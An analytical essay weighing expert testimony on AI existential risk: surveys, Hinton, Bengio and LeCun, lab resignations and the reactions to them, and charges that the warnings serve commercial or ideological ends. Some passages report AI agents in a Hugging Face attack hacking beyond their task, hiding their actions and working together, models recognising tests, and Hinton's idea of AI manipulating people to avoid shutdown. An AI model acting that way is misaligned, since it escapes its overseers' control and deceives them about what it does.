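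By that standard, the surveys are good evidence that worry about existential risk extends well beyond the few famous researchers who warn of it, but poor evidence that the risk is 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 50. The 2023 survey also included a question much closer to what the respondents know, about Russell's worry that a very capable system will do literally what people tell it, even when they meant something else. This is roughly the third step of the case for AI risk. Fifty-four percent called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

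## Researchers who changed their minds or resigned

A researcher who fills in a survey on AI spends about 16 minutes on it and risks nothing by answering. Researchers who reverse a position they took in public, or quit a well-paid job over it, have probably thought harder, and they give up some pride or money. They also know how the systems work, which a celebrity like Prince Harry presumably doesn't. And a convert's worry can't be put down to self-selection, as the AI safety field's can, since most of its members joined because they were already worried.

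It's easy to make too much of converts. Suppose that over a few years 15 percent of unworried researchers would become worried if the danger were real, and 5 percent would if it weren't. Each conversion would then multiply the odds of danger by 3, and two by researchers who reasoned independently would multiply them by 9. But if those were the only two conversions among 20 unworried researchers, counting the 18 who didn't change their minds would reduce that figure to about 1.2. Journalists write about researchers who become alarmed, and rarely about those who don't or whose worry fades. So a convert's reasons matter more than the conversion itself.

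### Why Hinton and Bengio became worried

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton told the *New York Times* he had believed general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He had also come to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly, while people have to explain things to each other in words.

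AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects what Hinton said that spring about how AI could go wrong. He was already arguing that AI would adopt control as a subgoal, and he added that systems much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. A system that can't pull a lever could get a person to pull it, and Hinton remarked that a good manipulator can invade a building in Washington without going there. This partly answers the objection that people could switch off a dangerous system, since the system might persuade them not to.

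In a 2018 interview, Yoshua Bengio told Martin Ford that he wasn't concerned about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, because their scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now". This objection was about the methods of the time, so better methods could overturn it. By March 2023 he had signed the letter calling for a pause. He has since said that ChatGPT made him greatly shorten his estimate of how long AI would take to match people.

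Bengio also gave the *Financial Times* an argument in May 2023 that doesn't depend on a forecast. "If we disagree it means we don't know," he said of the experts, and he argued that if people don't know whether AI could be dangerous, they must act to protect themselves. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much protection is needed, and the same reasoning would apply to any technology that experts disagree about.

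Both men changed their minds mainly about how soon machines will rival people. That is the first step of the argument for AI risk, and few people are better placed to judge it. Neither pointed to a new discovery about the goals such machines would have. Hinton's point about subgoals is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and others had published years earlier, so he isn't an independent source for it. His agreement is still some evidence for the idea, because he is highly qualified and had no reason to want it to be true, but it is weaker evidence than his judgement of the technology.

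### Hinton's two numbers

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton's independent assessment puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 percent. He usually gives 10 to 20 percent in public because he adjusts for the views of colleagues who are less worried.

Hinton deserves credit for separating his own estimate from the one he gives after taking his colleagues' views into account, since hardly anyone else in this debate does. But the distinction affects how much evidence his public number adds. Suppose his own estimate is exactly 50 percent and his colleagues' is 5 percent, the median answer to most of AI Impacts' survey questions. To reach 10 percent, he must give his own reasoning about a ninth of the weight, and to reach 20 percent, a third. For a listener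 who already knows the survey result, a figure of 10 percent from Hinton therefore mostly repeats it.

The lower number is closer to an informal poll of the people Hinton takes seriously, so Jensen Huang's complaint that it is one famous scientist's intuition isn't quite right. The higher number better reflects Hinton's own view of the evidence, but anyone who uses it should also ask why colleagues with much the same evidence give much lower numbers.

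### LeCun's reasons

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same progress and was not alarmed. AI Impacts quotes several of his reasons. In 2018 he said that the desire to take over the world is correlated "with testosterone" and not with intelligence. The next year he compared AI to early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts. He argued that engineers make mistakes with every new technology, but he saw no high risk that they would build an existential threat by accident. In 2023 he called the size of the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown" and said that governments should regulate products and leave research alone.

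The remark about testosterone is a good reply to the *Terminator* films but a poor one to Hinton, because he describes a machine that seeks control only as a means to other goals, without any lust for power.

Jetliner crashes made flying safer because each one killed a limited number of people and everyone else could look for the fault. The comparison holds for AI if its early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to teach people something. LeCun could cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as such a failure, since people survived it and have studied it closely. Hinton could answer that the agents hid what they were doing, and that more capable ones might hide it until it was too late to correct them. Much of their disagreement seems to be about whether AI's early failures will be survivable.

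If Anyone Builds It instead treats the split among the three prize-winners as a sign that the field is immature, since specialists in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. That immaturity is less reassuring than it would usually be, because AI developers grow their systems through training and can make them more capable every year without knowing how they work inside. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding it. The supplement compares AI developers to hypothetical physicists who could grow ever larger bombs in the same way, while most of the best of them warned of deadly radiation and the rest called the warning ridiculous.

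This is a strong argument against taking comfort from LeCun's dissent, but it is less helpful to a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the field is as immature as alchemy, nobody in it understands enough to be nearly certain of anything, including catastrophe. The supplement concedes that disagreement doesn't establish the book's thesis, and it tells readers to assess the arguments for themselves. It also compares AI researchers with the Manhattan Project's scientists, who it says would all have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because those scientists would have agreed about what happens if people use a weapon, while the dispute over AI is about whether the machine will misbehave at all.

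### Employees who quit

Employees of a frontier lab can report what goes on inside it, which an outside professor can't do, even if he can explain how neural networks learn. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had co-led a team working on alignment, so he was in a good position to see whether that was true. OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month amid disputes over how much priority to give safety.

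Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 was much less informative. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises" and cited a book on CosmoErotic Humanism, which Gizmodo reported with some amusement. Sharma had worked on safeguards and may well have seen worrying things, but he didn't name the threat, so nobody can check his warning.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself, and "gambling with our lives".

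The rest of the thread gave some of the researcher's reasons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports his prediction that superhuman AI would soon be able to break into any computer, transform whole fields overnight and gain "real power and resources". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to build superhuman AI first because no one else would act responsibly.

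Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't answered the essential question of what people are supposed to do about AI risk. That is a little unfair, because he did suggest part of an answer. The software blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the answer might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that the final stretch towards superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

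### What his colleagues and his boss said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

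Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is better evidence than his 10 percent estimate, though newspapers led with the estimate. People take jobs in alignment because they are worried, so a listener could have guessed that his estimate would be high and learns little from it. He is in charge of finding a plan and would presumably much rather say that he has one. He also knows at first hand whether a plan exists, whereas nobody knows the odds of extinction.

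Two more safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that extreme caution was now needed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In its official statement, Anthropic referred to some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

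On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the 10 percent, and he called it "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) gives more of the interview, although it credits the figure to Coxon instead of Hubinger. Hinton said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, because people have never faced a technology that might soon be smarter than they are. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 percent. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it isn't clear what rules out 1 percent.

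Hinton's answer was partly an echo, because the probability he gives publicly already allows for the beliefs of his colleagues, who include worried alignment researchers like Hubinger. Viewers could easily have taken it for a second opinion from a Nobel laureate. The real change was in his timescale. He told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps within 10. In February 2024 he had told the *Financial Times* that 10 percent over 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. The same number over one decade means roughly twice the risk per year, but 凤凰网's account of the interview gives no reason for the change.

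Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded on 13 September. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN. The day before, he had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he shared Coxon's worry about AI systems improving themselves. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on that kind of progress. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. That may be too simple, since people who agree that a danger is real can still disagree about its size, and someone who thinks it is smaller will naturally accept a milder remedy.

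### Why this resignation and not the others

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon was the most junior of the three, and his message was hardly new. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including co-founders of Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's thread, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time if things were moving too fast.

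paddo credits the replies: earlier resigners had met with silence from their companies, while Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Lichtenberg puts more weight on the audience, which had turned against data centres during 2026 and was ready to hear something bad about AI companies. Both probably contributed. Hubinger's reply alone got 37 million views within two days, six times as many as Leike's resignation, and it's hard to believe that a post by an alignment researcher would have travelled so far in 2024.

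Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or more credible than Leike.

Some of Coxon's opponents attacked him personally, calling him a Democratic operative and pointing out that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers this ordinary media coordination and thinks Coxon is sincere. People still employed at Anthropic also said Coxon was correct, which a press embargo can't explain.

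Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have vested after six, so he left with none of them shortly before the company went public. This makes his warning testimony against interest, at least as far as Anthropic is concerned. He kept his OpenAI shares, but a ban on better models would be unlikely to raise their value.

### What Coxon was in a position to know

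Coxon's thread mixed claims about what his colleagues believe, how the labs behave and what AI will do to humanity, and his job qualified him much better to make some of these claims than others.

Coxon is a good witness to his colleagues' beliefs because he had worked beside them for three years. Hubinger, Marks and Benton count as separate witnesses, since each confirmed his account by reporting his own beliefs. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Coxon's sharpest critics, thinks this is the most important part of the thread. But it's still unclear how common the belief is, because people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to post than people who thought he was exaggerating. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the frontier labs holds similar views, but he isn't sure it is a majority.

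His testimony about the labs' behaviour is weaker than his opening post suggests. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would later force a company to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. This prediction is plausible, but an outsider could make it equally well. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that he never called the safety work at either company fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it.

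He did report one first-hand observation. He told Axios that models now recognise when people are testing them and reason about it, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The public record is better evidence of actual carelessness than anything in the thread. Lambert points out in Interconnects that, by OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face affair, its models misbehaved over a period of months, and in some cases the company didn't learn of the hacks for weeks.

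Coxon knew little more about the likelihood of extinction than an informed outsider does. Someone who works on pretraining can see how fast models are improving, so his forecast of very capable systems deserves some weight. But his reasons don't show that such systems would cause human extinction. He wrote that they will be able to acquire power, which doesn't establish that they will try to. He didn't explain why training would produce goals that nobody intended, or how a system with such goals would kill everyone. He also didn't give a probability of his own in the thread. Of the five steps, he vouched for the first, touched on the fourth and left out the third and fifth.

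His colleagues' support doesn't fill that gap. Each of them gave separate evidence of what they themselves believed. But they work at one company and have heard the same arguments, so agreement among three of them about the danger may be little stronger evidence than one person's judgment.

Lambert doubts even the forecast of capabilities. Researchers at the labs reason that AI already does much of the work of building AI and is superhuman at some of it, so it will soon take over the rest and improve ever faster. He thinks they underrate how much still depends on the people who build models and allocate computing power, and how badly current models do at creative and intuitive work. He grants that these researchers have repeatedly been right about AI, but says many of them, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" and have lost touch with how outsiders see things. If so, working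 at a frontier lab makes researchers worse at judging the better information they get there.

### Is a builder an expert on catastrophe?

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the labs think, but sees much less reason to believe that they understand how the world works outside their technical specialty. He thinks the media rarely separate the two. He also thinks their argument is missing a step. Even if machines become superintelligent, try to take over and can't be unplugged, someone still has to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and Marcus has never seen anyone do that well. He found this part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak and unconvincing, and thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

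Hinton at least names some routes, such as cyberattacks and a deadly virus designed by an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer more generally that an amateur who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start in a world where people run the power stations, so Marcus is right to ask for more detail. His objection counts against Hubinger's claim that AI may kill all humans, but much less against the claim that people may permanently lose control of the future, which would also be an existential catastrophe and doesn't require an AI to kill everyone.

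Marcus's headline goes further than his argument. He doubts that machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon, and he expects superintelligence eventually. Those are reasons to think extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, but they don't justify a flat assurance that it won't happen. Marcus also has no more standing as an expert on wars with machines than Coxon does.

The science writer Philip Ball is more suspicious of the whole discussion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he finds it odd that a junior researcher set off a political scramble with claims that Bostrom and others had been making for years. Marcus thinks it absurd to call Coxon entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Ball is dismayed that reporters hardly asked where the claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology know best. He blames the industry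 for teaching the public to see its leaders as men of genius whose work is beyond everyone else. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

Ball and Bender are right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on what it will do to society. Derbyshire might have asked Hinton which part of his estimate came from his knowledge of neural networks. But Ball's account of the fear as a story imposed by the industry doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, and it fits some of the researchers badly. Bengio spent his career at a university and dismissed the danger for years after Bostrom's book became a best-seller.

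Defenders of the insiders can reply that somebody has to judge the technology. The people who build it usually understand it best and see the newest systems first. AI Impacts gives both reasons for collecting developers' opinions, and adds that developers often make the decisions that drive the industry, which matters even if their fears are wrong. A government would want to know if a company's own staff thought its product might kill everyone, just as it would want to know if an airline's engineers refused to fly on its planes.

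Other evidence doesn't depend on anyone's credentials. A reader who answered Lambert in the comments pointed to an investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood, of the attack on Hugging Face. According to that reader, the agents knew that hacking the company was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely stopped them. Nobody had intended the agents to work together. Lambert finds it encouraging that they were still more or less trying to do their assigned task. The reader replied that someone will eventually give such a system a badly worded or malicious instruction, and that obedience won't help then.

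## The charge that the warnings serve the people who make them

Jacob Coxon took care to write in his resignation thread that the fear inside the labs was not a marketing stunt, presumably because he knew how many people think it is. Other critics suspect other motives. They have made at least four charges, and evidence that disposes of one may not touch the rest:

- The warnings are advertising, because they make the product sound powerful.
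- They are a bid for regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by an industry to suit its own interests, because strict rules would shut out smaller competitors.
- They express the ideology of a small network of donors and the people it funds.
- They distract the public from harms that AI already does.

Finding a motive for a warning changes its strength as evidence but doesn't refute it. Suppose a listener puts the danger at 5 percent and thinks a lab's chief executive is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it isn't. His warning, with this likelihood ratio of 3, raises her estimate to about 14 percent. She then learns that warnings attract investors, and decides that he would warn with a probability of 60 percent if the danger were real and 50 percent if it weren't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, and the same warning raises her estimate from 5 percent to only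 about 6. If he would warn in either case, her estimate should return to 5 percent. She should go lower only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and neither greed nor ideology makes that likely.

### Extinction as a sales pitch

Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still be part of the sale, "intentional or not". In his account, companies that hope to be the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the September 2026 warnings came. An Associated Press report, ABC News'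 *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), concluded that the companies had seen Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital.

This version is hard to disprove because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But it assumes that alarm helps to sell AI, and the evidence for that is thin. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the pause letter of March 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush to build more such systems then provoked the warnings. Serazio's own research also fits the assumption poorly. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the advertising they pay for, companies seem to prefer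 subjects like book clubs and children's fan letters. Investors may respond to talk of extinction differently from television viewers, but nobody has shown this.

A cruder version of the charge is that executives invented the fear to sell their product. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers it mainly with dates. Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

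Alexander also looks at people who don't stand to profit from the warnings. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, only Yann LeCun runs an AI company, and he is the only one who isn't worried.

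Alexander concludes that all the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He is right that the fear wasn't invented, but his conclusion is too strong for Serazio's version, since someone can believe something in 2013 and still find it useful in 2026. Amodei's early worry and his later business are also partly connected, because anyone who expects AI to be enormously powerful has a reason both to fear it and to found a company. The dates show that the belief came before the product, but not how much the stock market influences the timing and volume of the warnings.

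What companies give up is better evidence of their motives than what they say. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). The cancellation seems unlikely to have been a way to advertise the model, but OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, so it may have had little choice.

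### Rules that keep rivals out

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had dismissed worries about AI in 2015, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human ...". Business Insider reported that he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. He objected most to proposals to require licences, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea", but he favoured "thoughtful regulation" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The same month, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

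The economics behind the charge are sound. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the licence, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend all of it. Developers who give their models away have even less to pay with, and they can't control how other people use them. The proposal Ng described was also real, since Sam Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models.

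David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay admitting he was "deeply afraid" and, as 404 Media quotes it, comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws (full post in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called this "perplexing" because he thought Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

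A company that wants to capture its regulator should back laws that cost its rivals more than itself, and oppose laws that mainly bind itself. California's SB 1047 was a fairly clear test of this. *What Comes After SB 1047?* reports that the bill would have made developers of large models liable for certain harms, created an auditing industry and a regulator to oversee it, and protected whistleblowers. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would never have met its threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round to it after legislators adopted some of its suggestions.

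OpenAI's conduct does look self-interested, but it only partly fits Ng's account. The company asked for a regulator in general terms, then fought a bill that would have exposed it to lawsuits. Large companies seem to favor regulation most before it has been drafted. The record also fits Stuart Russell's claim in September 2023 that the technology industry had held back regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*).

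Sacks's charge fits Anthropic's record even less well. The state law Anthropic had most recently endorsed, California's SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and very few start-ups. Legislators could lower such thresholds later, and start-ups could suffer indirectly if a large company stopped giving away the models they build on. But relying on either would be a slow and expensive way for a company to hold back start-ups.

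Some people with no financial stake in the outcome also supported the bill. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson endorsed it in *In Support of SB 1047*, just after returning to his university from two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill and had never offered him equity. His support therefore counts for more than Anthropic's, though his expertise was in quantum computing and he had no special knowledge of liability law.

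By September 2026 the charge had supporters on the left as well. Matt Stoller, who campaigns against monopolies, saw the more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed (*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, 2026). Timothy Noah, writing in the *New Republic*, wanted regulation but didn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). This charge is better than Ng's because it doesn't require the companies to want strict rules, only to help write them. It is no reason to doubt the danger, since both men could hold their view even if the danger were real.

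### One network with shared donors

Critics who agree on little else trace the warnings to a single network. On the left, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which seeks to do the most good) and longtermism (which stresses the far future). On the right, Sacks speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy writer Dean Ball presented the California state senator behind the bill as a defender of the effective altruists' position.

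The critics have a point about the money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has paid for a large share of the field's research and policy work. Agreement among fifty of its grantees is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent sources.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who sympathizes mostly with AI safety, sets out Torres's argument that the people who want to slow AI down can't be trusted because they come from the same movements as the people who want to speed it up. Torres thinks they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe alignment is solved. Häggström admits that some of this matches what has already happened, since the heads of the three leading labs have endorsed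 safety in public and raced ahead anyway. But he complains that Gebru and Torres spend page after page on connections to eugenics and Christian ideas of the end times, which have no bearing on whether the danger exists. He also found that they cut off a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton just before Hinton says that bias and discrimination need urgent attention.

Torres and Sacks can't both be right about what the network's members want. Torres thinks they are secretly on the side of the people who want to speed up AI development, while Sacks thinks they are sabotaging those people.

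The fear is not confined to one donor network. Yoshua Bengio dismissed it for years before adopting it, and most of the academics in AI Impacts' surveys don't work for anyone Moskovitz funds. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong. *Qiushi* is unlikely to depend on Californian grants. Its editors may well have taken the idea from Western writers, so the article is better evidence that the fear has spread beyond the donor network than that anyone reached it independently.

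### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

AI ethics researchers have a different concern, that hypothetical harms take limited attention away from real ones. A company can discuss hypothetical harms without consequence, while discussing real ones leads to lawsuits and regulation. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the debate had again turned to existential risk and away from present dangers, and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) blamed the press, arguing that its obsession with doomsday hides the fact that America's public interest regulators no longer function.

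Häggström noticed that the complaint comes mostly from ethicists, and that safety researchers hardly ever ask them to be quieter. He also says that if the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI, each article about extinction takes the place of one about bias. But he adds that alarming stories might make people care more about AI in general, and some of that concern could extend to bias and surveillance.

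In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

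These are the effects of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

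Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two effects in the top row and the +0.18 clearly remained significant. So five headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

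One result does favour the critics. In the second study, readers of the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of 10, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found a small, insignificant effect in the other direction. The drop was probably a fluke, but defenders of the warnings should still mention it.

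The experiments answer a narrower question than the critics ask. Someone who rates two dangers from 1 to 10 can give both a 9, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time. Comparing people who read the warnings with people who read nothing is also generous to the warnings, because the critics' alternative is the article about surveillance that an editor would otherwise have printed. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* reduce alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

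The limited evidence about institutions is weak but points the same way. Häggström cites a review by Erich Grunewald, which found that attention to AI ethics, by several measures, rose substantially during the rest of 2023 after the two open letters on AI risk. ChatGPT could have caused that rise as easily as the letters. Still, the review is some evidence against the claim that AI ethics lost attention that year.

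Even if warnings about future AI were shown to crowd out attention to present harms, that would leave open what to do about it. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies with a principle from ordinary risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before it is safe to ignore. The critics would therefore need to argue that the risk is negligible, and Häggström complains that they rarely try.

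### Governments from Bletchley to Shenzhen

If the charges had seriously damaged the field, the damage should show in how governments treated it. Governments changed their attitude several times in three years, but authority explains less of this than either side tends to assume.

The field's standing rose very fast in 2023. The question of extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, and that November the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries agreed that AI could do catastrophic harm. ChatGPT, which ministers could try for themselves, probably got their attention, and the experts then told them what to be afraid of. The statement signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the labs had come out only five months before the summit, but the signers' fame alone probably doesn't explain the change. Musk, Hawking and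 Gates had been at least as famous in 2015, before ChatGPT, and no government called a summit then.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they mustn't distract policymakers, although it didn't rule out catastrophe.

In California the following year, opponents of SB 1047 also appealed to authority. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but Fei-Fei Li, a celebrated AI researcher at Stanford, wrote an article against it. Members of Congress cited her, and Nancy Pelosi called her "California's top AI academic and researcher". Lovely points out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that none of them mentioned Li's billion-dollar AI start-up, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill.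 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and named Li to a new group of advisers the same day. He said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That is an argument for a broader law, so lobbying looks like the better explanation for the veto. The scientists' standing could hardly decide the matter when there were eminent people on both sides, and no serious incident had yet forced anyone to act.

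Authority counted for even less at the Paris summit in February 2025. Days earlier, about 100 experts led by Bengio had published the first *International AI Safety Report* to inform the summit. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from its name, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He also advised governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules. So the capture charge had become American policy eight months before Sacks used it against Anthropic. The United States had elected a president who wanted to win a race with China, and no change in the evidence about AI risk justified the shift.

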